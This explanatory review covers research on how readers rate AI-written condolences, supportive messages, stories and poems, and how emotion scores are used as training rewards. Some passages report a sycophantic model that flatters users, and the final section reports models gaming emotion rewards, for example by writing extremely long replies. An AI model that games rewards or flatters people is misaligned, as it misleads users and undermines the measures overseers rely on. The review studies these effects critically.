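The AI was rated more empathic than the human listeners only when people had wanted an AI. When people had wanted a human but got an AI, its ratings were about the same as the human listeners'. Yet a model judge's ratings showed no difference in empathy between the AI's replies to the two groups.

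Technique, length and averaging all concern the text, so they can't explain why similar text earned different ratings. Participants' expectations must have mattered, including what they thought of talking to a machine (see the next section). Shi and colleagues could randomise the partner participants were given but not which partner they preferred, so they can't tell whether getting the preferred partner raises ratings or whether people who choose an AI simply like its style more.

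### The tenth reading

A rating of one message can't show how readers respond to the formula once it's repeated. "Anyone would find that hard" may be just what Marta needs on the first night, though by the tenth she may be able to predict it. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect readers to notice the cadence after several exchanges, but their raters each saw only four to eight replies, all to other people's posts.

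Evidence from repeated use is mixed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the numbers inside the model to make some versions warm and personal and others cool and formal. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cool ones.

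Participants' sense that the model understood them also fell, by 1.7 points a week on average and faster with the warm versions. But the warm versions kept some of their advantage, scoring about 10 points higher on this measure over the whole month.

That may reconcile the result with *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. One group talked to a sycophantic model, which tends to agree with users and flatter them. Across repeated sessions, participants consistently found it more understanding and helpful than the alternatives.

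In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), users' average rating of a companion program's immediate helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Over those 14 days, their opening accounts of what was wrong got about 3.4% shorter each day, or more than a third shorter overall. They may have learned that the program needed little detail, or they may have wanted to tell it less. Helpfulness is also different from empathy. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions were no more helpful than the cool ones at any stage.

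In the six-week coaching trial by Li and colleagues, users' views of the chatbot also improved modestly, whichever version they had. But the 18 participants who dropped out may have been the ones who liked it least.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the paraphrase-validate-advise formula. The warm models in Kirk and colleagues' trial also joked and claimed to have had experiences, and the sycophantic one took the user's side. To test the formula, researchers could send people a reply every day for ten days. Half would always get replies that follow the formula, and the other half would get equally good replies in varied forms.

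### Is the recipient better off?

A high empathy rating doesn't establish that the message helped, as the French trial of condolence letters to bereaved families showed. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being before and after the four weeks. The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a chat, but this effect shrank over time, and they made no detectable difference to emotional or social health at the end. Participants assigned to discuss emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

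A good experience can still change what people do next. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, 70% of those who had chatted with the AI for five minutes said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had chatted with a person. Whether that preference is good for them depends partly on whom they would otherwise talk to.

Thornton argues that even a clear benefit might not settle whether people should use AI for empathy. He compares AI empathy to a placebo, which can make patients feel better although it contains no active drug. Doctors who accept that placebos work can still object to prescribing them. Similarly, Marta could sleep better after talking to a chatbot and still wish she had called her sister.

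## Does it matter who the reader thinks wrote it?

Readers usually rate the same words as less empathic when they believe a machine wrote them. The drop is largest when they rate their connection to the writer, and smaller when they rate how accurately the message describes their situation. Researchers disagree about whether these readers are prejudiced against machines or responding to something real.

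### Separating the words from the name on them

Suppose a researcher gives one group of bereaved people condolences from a chatbot and another group condolences from human volunteers, and truthfully tells each group who wrote them. If the two sets get the same rating, they may be equally well written. Or the chatbot's may be better written, but readers rated them lower because they knew a chatbot wrote them. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because both the text and the stated author differ between the groups.

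The solution is to vary them separately. Half of the machine-written messages carry the label "human" and half the label "AI", and so do the human-written ones, which makes four groups. The source effect is the difference made by who actually wrote the message: the average rating of the machine-written messages minus that of the human-written ones, across both labels. The label effect is the difference made by who the reader believes wrote it: the average under the label "AI" minus the average under "human", across both sources. A truthful comparison changes both at once, so it measures their sum:

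truthful difference = source effect + label effect

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) used this design with people who had recorded a spoken account of a complicated personal situation. Either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant wrote each person a reply of similar length. The recipients were then told, truthfully or not, who had written the reply, and rated it from 1 to 7. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course page, recalculates the effects from the public data on 455 people. The last column adds the two effects.

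| Rating | Source effect | Label effect | Truthful difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
| The reply was accurate | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

Machine-written replies made readers feel more heard, but labeling them as AI nearly canceled that advantage, as Wakslak notes in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*. A comparison using only truthful labels would have suggested that Bing Chat and the human writers were about equally good. The AI label reduced how heard readers felt as much for human-written replies as for machine-written ones, so readers weren't just noticing flaws in the machine's text once they knew to look.

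The content of the replies could plausibly explain the source effect. Outside raters scored Bing Chat's replies higher than the human writers' for emotional support (5.8 against 4.6) and lower for practical support (3.3 against 4.3). Bing Chat was also slightly better at guessing how sad people had said they were, with an average error of 1.2 points against 1.6.

### The same kind of reply under two names

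Researchers can isolate the effect of the label by keeping the source of the text constant. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed a person had written theirs.

In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back. Those who believed their partner was human rated the reply as more empathic (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025) repeated this study with a different model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* and found a larger effect among 272 people (d = 0.47).

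Across the nine studies, the label also changed how readers felt. People who thought a human had replied reported more positive and fewer negative feelings, and felt more supported. The pattern held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models.

Suspicion had a similar effect. Among people who believed their partner was human, those who suspected the partner had used AI perceived less empathy and support, although nobody had suggested it to them. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because a stilted reply could both arouse suspicion and earn a low rating. Zhao's smaller study found no reliable link.

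*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the labels. People rated medical advice as less empathic when it was labeled "AI" (d = 0.27) or "human + AI" (d = 0.26) than when it was labeled "human". If readers treat condolences the same way, Marta's colleague would gain little by telling her that he had worked on the model's draft himself.

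Rubin and colleagues also tested which parts of empathy depend on the label. They prompted the model to write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or care. For Marta, these might be "The quiet must make the nights longer", "My heart is breaking with yours" and "I want to help you get through this". According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same under both labels, but rated those that emphasised shared feeling or care as more empathic when they thought a person had written them.

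This makes sense if readers treat the sentences as claims. Marta can check the line about the quiet against her own experience of nights, whoever wrote it. But "My heart is breaking" is a claim about the writer, and if the writer is a program, she has good reason to think it false.

### When the reader is an outsider

The label seems to matter less when people read a message meant for someone else. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked online participants to rate advice for a friend facing a break-up. GPT-4 wrote 50 of the texts and people wrote the other 50. Each participant rated five texts, all under the same label.

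Festor and colleagues found no significant label effect on any rating in the first experiment, which also had a group with no label. But 31% of the participants couldn't correctly recall their instructions, so many had probably missed the label. Festor and colleagues excluded them, leaving groups of 218, 268 and 155 people. Such uneven groups are a warning sign, because people who remember a label may differ from those who don't.

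In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a person or a robot. Whichever label they saw, the 500 participants included in the analysis rated machine-written advice higher than human-written advice for understanding the friend's emotional state (4.17 against 3.50 out of 5, d = 0.68) and for overall quality (d = 0.53). Pooled results from earlier research show a similar advantage for machine-written replies, about half a standard deviation.

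The label effects were smaller. Calling the advice AI-written lowered its ratings for quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (d = 0.21), although the actual source made no detectable difference to emotional empathy. People rated emotional empathy by judging whether the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations" to the friend's. A program has never been through a break-up, so a lower score under the AI label is hardly a bias. The drop was surprisingly small, from an average of 3.41 to 3.08, which suggests that people judged mainly by the wording even on this question.

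Festor and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a bias against AI, and suggest that people may have become used to machine-written text, but their results are less clear than that. They counted a result as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the label had no effect, was below .01. The label effects on understanding and care had p-values of .04 and .012, which would have been significant at the more common threshold of .05. Even in the first experiment, the average rating was lower under the "AI" label than under the "human" label in all eight comparisons (four ratings for each source), by 0.04 to 0.22 points.

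The texts may also have weakened the effect. Festor and colleagues chose the ones that earlier readers had found most human-like, from a collection in which both the people and the model had tried to sound human. None of the participants needed comforting, and a stranger's break-up gives a reader little reason to care whether anyone feels for the person involved.

### Choosing one and rating the other higher

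In the experiments so far, the researchers decided who got which message. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports four studies in which participants chose the source themselves and were always told the truth about it. In three of them, people imagined situations such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, then drew a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, 148 people described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them.

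Participants chose the human reply between 57% and 62% of the time. But they rated the AI replies they had chosen higher than the human ones, both for empathy and for how heard they felt. Among student participants, the gap in empathy ratings was 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It was 0.18 in another student sample, where the human replies came from crisis responders or from writers whose replies other people had judged highly empathic. For replies to people's own experiences, it was 0.26.

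The researchers call this the "AI empathy choice paradox", but it is less paradoxical than it sounds, because people choose before they read and rate afterwards. They may have expected the AI replies to be worse, and they may also want something from a human that the rating questions don't cover. Each source was rated only by people who had just chosen it, so the ratings don't show how someone who avoided the AI would have rated its reply.

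Some evidence suggests that people want something besides better wording. In *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier report of five of the studies by Rubin and colleagues, participants could get an immediate AI reply or wait for a human. Some were willing to wait up to two years, even when the human would only read their story and not answer. But longer waits didn't deter people more than shorter ones, so many were probably expressing a principle rather than seriously planning to wait. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

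### Is the discount a response to information?

One argument holds that readers are right to value a message less when a machine wrote it:

- Comforting someone costs time, attention and emotional energy. People spend these more readily on those who matter to them, so a caring message is evidence of closeness and of future help.
- A machine-written message costs almost nothing, so it provides no such evidence.
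- A reader who discounts it is therefore responding to information, even if every word is the same.

The psychologist Anat Perry, a co-author of the study by Rubin and colleagues, defends a version of this in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), describing empathic messages as "costly signals" that lose credibility when AI writes or edits them. *Empathy as a predictive signal* adds that empathy becomes a weaker guide to future commitment when it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced. Desmond Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship that each can turn to later.

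Suppose Marta thinks her colleague is equally likely to be a real friend or merely polite. If 60% of friends and 15% of polite colleagues would write such a message themselves, receiving one should raise her estimate that he is a friend from 50% to 80%, because a friend is four times as likely to send it. If a language model makes the message almost effortless, perhaps 90% of friends and 75% of polite colleagues would send one, and her estimate should rise only to about 55%.

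If half of each kind use a model and Marta can't tell which, her estimate should rise to about 63%. A friend who wrote every word himself would then get less credit than before. In BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that as people come to assume every message is machine-written, messages may all stop seeming sincere.

The claim that effort matters has some experimental support. Perry reports experiments that varied how much effort a storyteller and a responder put in, and found that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. In all four choice studies, however, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, although they knew the source. They may have been judging effort by how thorough a reply looked, or answering as if the AI were a person. Effort still seemed to matter more when it came from a human. In the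 second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 points more empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI ones.

The claim about future commitment fits Marta's colleague better than it fits most of the experiments. Participants thought they were hearing from an anonymous stranger, who wasn't going to help them later, whatever the label. They may still have taken the message as a sign of future help, a habit that works well among friends. Or they may have valued knowing that a person had spent a minute thinking about them, even if no help would follow.

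A machine-written message still carries some signal. Marta's colleague remembered her father's death and decided to write, like someone who signs a printed sympathy card. How much credit the sender keeps is partly an empirical question. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 Japanese readers to rate the supposed writers of texts such as a thank-you letter, a letter to a friend in hospital and an encyclopedia entry. The readers then learned that AI had written or edited some percentage of the text, and rated the writer again.

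After disclosure, readers generally found the authors less caring, trustworthy, competent and likeable, especially in social and personal writing. They said the text seemed less sincere or the author had made less effort. Ratings fell more for the hospital letter than for the encyclopedia entry, whereas a general dislike of machines would have lowered both about equally. This difference supports the argument that readers value the effort behind a text. But the readers had at first believed the author was human, so some of the drop may reflect annoyance at having been misled.

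The data from Yin and colleagues are the clearest evidence that not all of the discount is information. The AI label lowered ratings of how accurately the reply summed up what people had said, although its accuracy doesn't depend on who wrote it. Those ratings fell by 0.32 points, about a third of the 0.93-point drop for connection. If the same bias affected both ratings equally, it would explain about a third of the lost connection, and the other explanations would account for the rest. This estimate is rough, because people who feel less connected may also rate everything else lower.

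### Two replies

Some psychologists argue that comfort is real whatever its source. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (*In praise of empathic AI*, 2024) set aside whether a machine can have empathy and ask how its words make people feel. They point out that people become attached to characters they know are fictional. They also cite an experiment in which people who confided in a chatbot felt as good as those who confided in a person. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the conversations in that experiment lasted 25 minutes, and talking about feelings had emotional benefits whether people believed their partner was human or AI.

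This doesn't refute the argument from effort, because Marta could sleep better after reading a message that told her nothing about her colleague. Inzlicht and colleagues themselves accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them. Comfort also depends partly on the label. Rubin and colleagues' participants felt better when they thought a human had replied, though they rated the replies positively under both labels.

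Others think that the discount is largely prejudice, which may fade. According to APS Observer, *AI-Generated Empathy* suggests that people mistrust technology in general, especially when it is new. Yin and colleagues asked participants to rate their attitude to Bing Chat from −3 to +3. In the reanalysis on the course page, the gap in feeling heard between the two labels was about:

label gap = 0.90 − 0.41 × attitude

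People with a neutral attitude felt 0.90 points less heard under the AI label, while those with an attitude of +2 felt only 0.08 points less heard. Nakano and colleagues also found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. But neither study changed anyone's attitude or knowledge and then measured the effect. If participants rated Bing Chat after reading its reply, liking the reply could also have improved their attitude.

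There is no clear sign yet that the discount is fading. Zhao collected data in late 2025 and found an effect at least as large as the original study's. But Zhao's participants were considerably older, with a median age of 46.5 against an average of 28.4 in the first study, which could have hidden a decline among younger people.

### What would decide between them

If readers are responding to effort and commitment, the label should matter more when the message comes from someone they will see again than when it comes from a stranger. It should matter less when the human message also took little effort. A researcher could test this by telling some people that their colleague had copied a condolence from a website in ten seconds. If they valued it as little as a machine-written one, the lack of effort would explain why. If they still preferred the colleague's message, the preference would come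 from something about machines.

A more demanding test would check whether colleagues who write their own condolences go on to help more than those who use a model. Researchers could record how each colleague wrote their message, then count who visited or helped over the next six months. If the two groups helped equally, Marta would be wrong to expect less help from a colleague who had used a model.

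If people recovered equally well over the following weeks whether they were told a person or a machine wrote the messages, even though they rated the messages differently at the time, that would support the claim that comfort is real whatever its source. Prejudice would be the better explanation if the machine label still lowered ratings of qualities that don't depend on the author, such as accuracy, and if the gap in ratings shrank among people randomly assigned to use a good chatbot for several months.

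The gap could shrink because ratings of messages labelled "AI" rise as people lose their mistrust, or because ratings of messages labelled "human" fall as readers stop believing that a person wrote them. The second would confirm Perry's warning, so researchers need to report both averages, not just the difference.

### Blind and labelled tests

A blind test hides the source from readers, so it measures the effect of the words alone, while a labelled test also includes the effect of the reader's relationship with the sender, including what the reader believes about the sender. A developer can use a blind test to find out which of two versions of a chatbot writes better condolences. To find out whether the chatbot comforts its users, the developer needs a labelled test, because users know they are talking to a machine.

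When Marta first reads the colleague's message, she probably assumes that he wrote it, so the blind result may be a fair guide to her first reaction. If she later learns that a model wrote it, she may revise her opinion of the message and of him. To measure this, researchers would have to tell readers the truth after the first rating and ask them to rate again, as Nakano and colleagues did, but with messages from someone the readers know.

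Readers may still guess who wrote a message when it has no label. Someone who suspects AI in a blind test is reacting partly to the supposed author, so researchers should ask at the end who each reader thought had written the message. In a labelled test, they should check that readers noticed the label and report the results with and without those who didn't.

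## Do machine-written stories and poems move readers?

People who don't know the source often prefer machine-written poems to those of famous poets, and some report strong feelings about them. The evidence for stories is more mixed. Readers of 200 short stories felt slightly less absorbed in those by ChatGPT than in those by students, and literary experts have usually preferred human writers.

Literature needs a different test from supportive messages because its readers haven't asked for support. If Marta opens a novel about a dying father a month after the funeral, it doesn't need to restate her situation, tell her that her feelings are normal or suggest leaving the radio on. She may even want it to make her cry. A comforting message should usually make her feel better, but a tragedy probably shouldn't leave its readers cheerful, so researchers ask how absorbed or moved readers felt.

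### Scoring absorption

Narrative transportation is absorption in the world of a story. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) describe it as a state that combines attention, mental images and feeling. They measured it with five statements that readers rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) after finishing a story. One was "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and another was about how vividly the reader pictured the characters. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which adapts the same questionnaire, also lists statements about picturing oneself at the scene, wanting to learn what happens and being emotionally affected.

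The score is the average. Suppose Marta reads a thriller and gives 7 for involvement, 6 for picturing the characters, 6 for picturing herself at the scene, 7 for wanting to know what happens and 1 for being emotionally affected:

(7 + 6 + 6 + 7 + 1) / 5 = 5.4

One reader was highly transported by the thriller, although it didn't move her emotionally. Transportation is therefore related to evoked emotion but isn't a direct measure of it.

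### Happier words, less absorbed readers

Appel and colleagues gave 100 German students 50 minutes to write a story of no more than 400 words that was "as entertaining as possible". Each student got a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) wrote a story on each of the same topics. LIWC, a word-counting program, then calculated the percentage of each story's words in categories such as positive emotion.

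Next, 380 people each read one of the 200 stories, chosen at random. Nobody mentioned AI to them until they had rated it.

| | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion words | 3.60% | 5.46% |
| Negative emotion words | 1.87% | 2.08% |
| Personal pronouns | 11.40% | 8.93% |
| "I", "me", "my" | 2.81% | 0.21% |
| Average length in words | 406 | 318 |
| Transportation (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 4.65 |
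| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation, such as finding the story thought-provoking (1 to 7) | 3.59 | 3.59 |

ChatGPT's stories had far more positive emotion words (d = 1.06), but their readers felt slightly less transported (d = 0.21). The share of positive words had a correlation of −.08 with transportation, which was not distinguishable from zero, although Appel and colleagues had predicted that emotional words would go with more transportation. Someone who used the count of positive words to pick the more absorbing stories would have mostly picked ChatGPT's.

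The researchers trace the difference in transportation to pronouns. Across the stories as people read them, ChatGPT's had 2.55 percentage points fewer personal pronouns. Each extra point went with about 0.07 points more transportation:

2.55 × 0.07 ≈ 0.18

Pronouns could account for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap. Differences in length and in positive words didn't explain it. A pronoun effect is plausible because a narrator who says "I" lets the reader see events from a character's point of view. But nobody changed the pronouns while keeping the rest of a story fixed, and students who wrote in the first person may also have revealed more of their characters' thoughts. Researchers could test the effect directly by rewriting the same third-person stories in the first person and giving each version to different readers.

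The gap was also only just statistically significant (p = .042), in a test that did not account for differences between individual stories, though this matters little with 200 stories. The result applies to an old model and to students rather than professional writers.

Word counts have been misleading in other ways too. In *Artificial Authenticity of AI-Generated Emotional Text*, Xie, Sherchan and Weng (2025) had ChatGPT make its stories more emotional. LIWC then gave the stories lower scores for authenticity, but human readers largely saw no difference. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that human authors name emotions outright 29% of the time, compared with 8% for AI. Instead of writing that a character "felt afraid", AI tends to describe a tightening chest and a cold sweat. A word list could miss the fear in that description, so it can underrate machine-written fiction as well as overrate it.

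*StoryScope* found that narrators explain the theme in 77% of AI-written stories, compared with 52% of human-written ones. An AI-written story about grief, for example, will typically end with the narrator stating what the character has learned. Some readers may find that satisfying, but others might prefer an ending that shows an empty house and leaves the lesson unstated.

### Poems that pass for human

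In the best-known test of poetry, Porter and Machery (2024) used ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to imitate ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-experts in that test identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than chance. They also rated the machine's poems higher for beauty and rhythm.

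Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were easier to understand. When readers explained their guesses, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about machine-written ones. For example, a machine-written poem in the style of Sylvia Plath was plainly about sadness, while a poem by T. S. Eliot satirised the readers of a now-defunct Boston newspaper.

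In a second experiment, 230 people rated ten poems without being told their source, and after rating each one guessed whether a human or a machine had written it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed these ratings in *Beauty Is Human*. The machine's poems averaged 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the poets' 4.18. Yet for each extra point readers gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a human had written it. Readers may have taken their enjoyment as evidence of a human author, which would have misled them because they enjoyed the machine's poems more. They called 61% of the machine's poems human, compared with 55% of the poets'.

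Readers may also enjoy a poem more because they already suspect that a person wrote it. Asking for the rating first doesn't rule this out, because readers can form that suspicion as they read. In the same experiment, readers rated poems they believed were written by humans 0.89 points higher than those they believed were written by AI. Telling other participants that the author was human rather than AI raised ratings by 0.81 points. A reader's guess may therefore affect ratings about as much as a label does. AI labels also lower ratings of supportive messages.

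Marklová and colleagues asked participants to guess who wrote each stanza before rating it, and found the same link between guess and rating. The 126 Czech speakers read stanzas that continued existing Czech poems, written either by the original poet or by GPT-4.5 Preview in March 2025. They guessed correctly 45.8% of the time, and familiarity with poetry didn't help. They rated the machine's stanzas as highly as the poets' or higher, but gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed were machine-written.

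Newer models can pass this test even in a form with strict rules. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, showed 144 Japanese students haiku by people and by six models. The students recognised haiku by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Their views of a haiku's fluency, coherence and poetic quality predicted whether they thought a human had written it, but not whether they were right.

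### Is liking a poem the same as being moved by it?

Porter and Machery's readers also rated how "moving" each poem was, and the machine's poems scored higher on that too. But the 14 qualities they rated were closely correlated (.77 on average), so the "moving" score may reflect general approval more than a separate emotional response.

*Human touch versus algorithm* (2026) offers a better way to separate them. In this study, 100 Romanian pupils aged 17 to 19 read four poems by authors on their school curriculum and four that GPT-4o wrote in the same authors' styles. They rated each poem from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it and, separately, on how strongly it made them feel joy, sadness, fear and other emotions. Half of them knew from the start which poems were machine-written. The table shows the average rating of the human poems minus that of the machine poems, so a negative number means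 the machine poems scored higher.

| Rating | Pupils who knew the source | Pupils who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | +0.44 | −0.18 |
| Creativity | +0.64 | −0.09 |
| Sadness | −0.22 | −0.44 |
| Fear | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| No emotion | −0.17 | +0.14 |

Pupils who knew the source preferred the human poems, while the others slightly preferred the machine's. The difference in liking between the human and machine poems changed by 0.62 points from one group to the other, but the difference in fear hardly changed. This suggests that knowing a machine wrote a poem can make people like it less without making it less frightening. However, pupils who knew the source were more likely to say that the machine's poems evoked no emotion, while those who didn't know were more likely to say this of the human poems.

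After the second group finished, the researcher revealed which poems GPT-4o had written and let the pupils change their answers. Their ratings of those poems tended to fall, especially among girls and pupils in humanities classes. The offer to change their answers may itself have suggested to pupils that they should.

The study is small and mostly descriptive. All the pupils came from four classes at one school. They always read the machine's poems last, when they may have been paying less attention. The extra sadness and fear may also reflect what the poems were about. GPT-4o's imitation of the poet Lucian Blaga included the line "I will be buried" and seven negated verbs, while Blaga's own poem had no negated verbs. A fairer comparison would match the poems more closely in subject and mood, and shuffle their order.

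Readers can also have strong feelings about a machine's poem because it leaves out what makes the original disturbing. *How AI poetry betrays our desire for human connection*, by Bishop, Santilli and colleagues, describes a pilot study in which eight students each read a poem by Emily Dickinson and three versions by GPT-4o that kept her first stanza. In one of her poems, a wish to live as freely as a bee ends with captives in a dungeon. GPT-4o's versions made the poem a peaceful escape into nature.

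Seven of the eight students thought the machine had written Dickinson's original. They found her images jarring. They called the machine's poems "soothing", "calming" and "relatable", and said the poems brought back memories. Being soothed is a real emotional effect, but a poem about a trapped mind may succeed by making readers uneasy, which would lower its score if they rated how pleasant it felt.

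Some of the students felt disappointed or even betrayed when they learned the truth. One had said that the poem they thought was machine-written felt "like a computer in my heart". Given how most of the group guessed, that poem was probably Dickinson's. If so, it felt cold because the student believed a machine had written it.

A story can also stir more emotion without readers liking it more. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology undergraduates compared 60 pairs of machine-written stories. In 20 of the pairs, one story came from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and the other from its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. The students judged R1's story more emotionally provoking 61% of the time, but more engaging only 39% of the time and better overall 43%. These figures are rough because there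 were only seven readers, but they show why researchers should ask about feeling and preference separately.

### Readers who want different things

Some studies find that readers prefer AI fiction, and others that they overwhelmingly reject it. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that the findings differ largely because readers value different things. They analysed five datasets containing 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 readers. For each story they measured 17 features, such as sentence length, variety of themes and changes in sentiment. They trained a separate program for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and checked which features most affected its predictions.

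The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly ordinary readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, rich vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, mostly experts, cared more about varied themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in sentiment.

A simplified example shows how this produces conflicting results. Suppose a machine's story scores 8 for readability and 3 for thematic variety, and a human's scores 4 and 7. Each reader's verdict is a weighted sum:

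verdict = weight₁ × readability + weight₂ × variety

A reader with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the machine's story 7.0 and the human's 4.6. A reader with the opposite weights gives them 4.0 and 6.4. Each reader clearly prefers one story, but both stories average 5.5 across the two readers. If a study recruited only one kind of reader, its results would show one story ahead.

Marco and colleagues report how often readers favoured the machine in four of the datasets:

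| Machine writer | Human writers | Readers | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, a small model | Average writers | 68 business students | 58% |
| Twelve language models | Writing students | 10 literature students | 23% |
| GPT-4 | The novelist Patricio Pron | 6 critics | 13% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* authors | 7 critics and writers | 2% |

The experts read work by better human writers than the business students did, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of better human writing. The models also differ, and all of them date from 2023 or earlier. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that emotional resonance is hard to capture with measurable features, so their reader profiles explain preferences better than they explain who will be moved.

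*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* gives a fairer comparison of expert and general readers, because both groups judged excerpts by the same writers and models. Writers from leading creative writing programmes and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, 28 readers with the same training as the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts for quality, while 516 college-educated general readers preferred the machine's. So expertise does seem to affect which writing readers prefer.

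The experts' verdict changed when the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of one author at a time. Experts then had a 58% chance of choosing the machine's excerpt for quality, and general readers had a 70% chance. Much of the experts' earlier objection may therefore have been to the models' clichéd default style rather than to anything a machine can't do. But the researchers asked readers to judge only quality and likeness to the author's style, not whether an excerpt had moved them.

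*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that experts explain their choices differently from other readers, discussing narrative voice, characters' inner lives and the purpose of particular images. The researchers also interviewed 21 writers who had taken part. Many became less confident in their own taste when they learned they had chosen AI writing over human work, and some questioned their expertise.

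The expert readers in these experiments judged models from 2024 or earlier, and only students judged GPT-5. The undergraduates in the story-pair study preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's 60% to 63% of the time, and 71% of the time for provoking emotion. The comparison included no human-written stories, so it shows progress between models but not whether GPT-5 can match a good novelist.

Those seven students also hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was .07. Readers using the same criteria on an older set of stories with larger differences in quality had reached about .72. The students may have disagreed because they wanted different things from a story. Careless rating seems a less likely explanation, because they kept a steady pace and each seemed to give consistent weight to particular qualities.

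A panel of model judges showed no such variety. The researchers had chosen it because its scores correlated .65 with human ratings of the older stories. On the new pairs, it rated the reasoning model's story higher 59 times out of 60, and it gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (r = −.70). It rated DeepSeek-R1 above V3 in 19 of 20 pairs, although the students leaned towards V3.

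## What happens when a model is trained to raise an emotion score?

The score usually goes up. It is much less certain that people feel better, because most of the evidence comes from simulated users and model judges. In several experiments the model also found unwanted ways to score well, such as writing extremely long replies. Some models trained to sound warm made more factual mistakes.

### From measure to reward

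If a developer has a model judge that scores condolences from 0 to 1, they can use it to train another model by reinforcement learning. The second model writes replies, the judge scores each one, and a program adjusts the second model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score, called the reward, is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer cares about, such as Marta's comfort.

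A common method, GRPO, compares several replies to the same message:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Four replies with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so training makes the last reply more likely and the first less likely. The advantages depend only on the rewards, so the last reply gets the same advantage whether it scored higher because it is kinder or because it is longer and the judge overrates long replies.

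Training is therefore a harder test of a measure than evaluation. A judge that overrates a few odd messages does little harm when it scores ordinary text, where such messages are rare. But during training, the model writes more and more of whatever the judge overrates.

### A simulated user as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese company Tencent, trained a model using rewards from a simulated user. A language model plays this user, who has a persona, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. It might play a daughter who went home to sleep the night her father died and wants to hear that it wasn't her fault.

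After each reply, the simulator estimates what the reply was meant to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the person would feel. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100, when it falls too low or after a fixed number of replies. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a final score of 65 gives a reward of 0.65.

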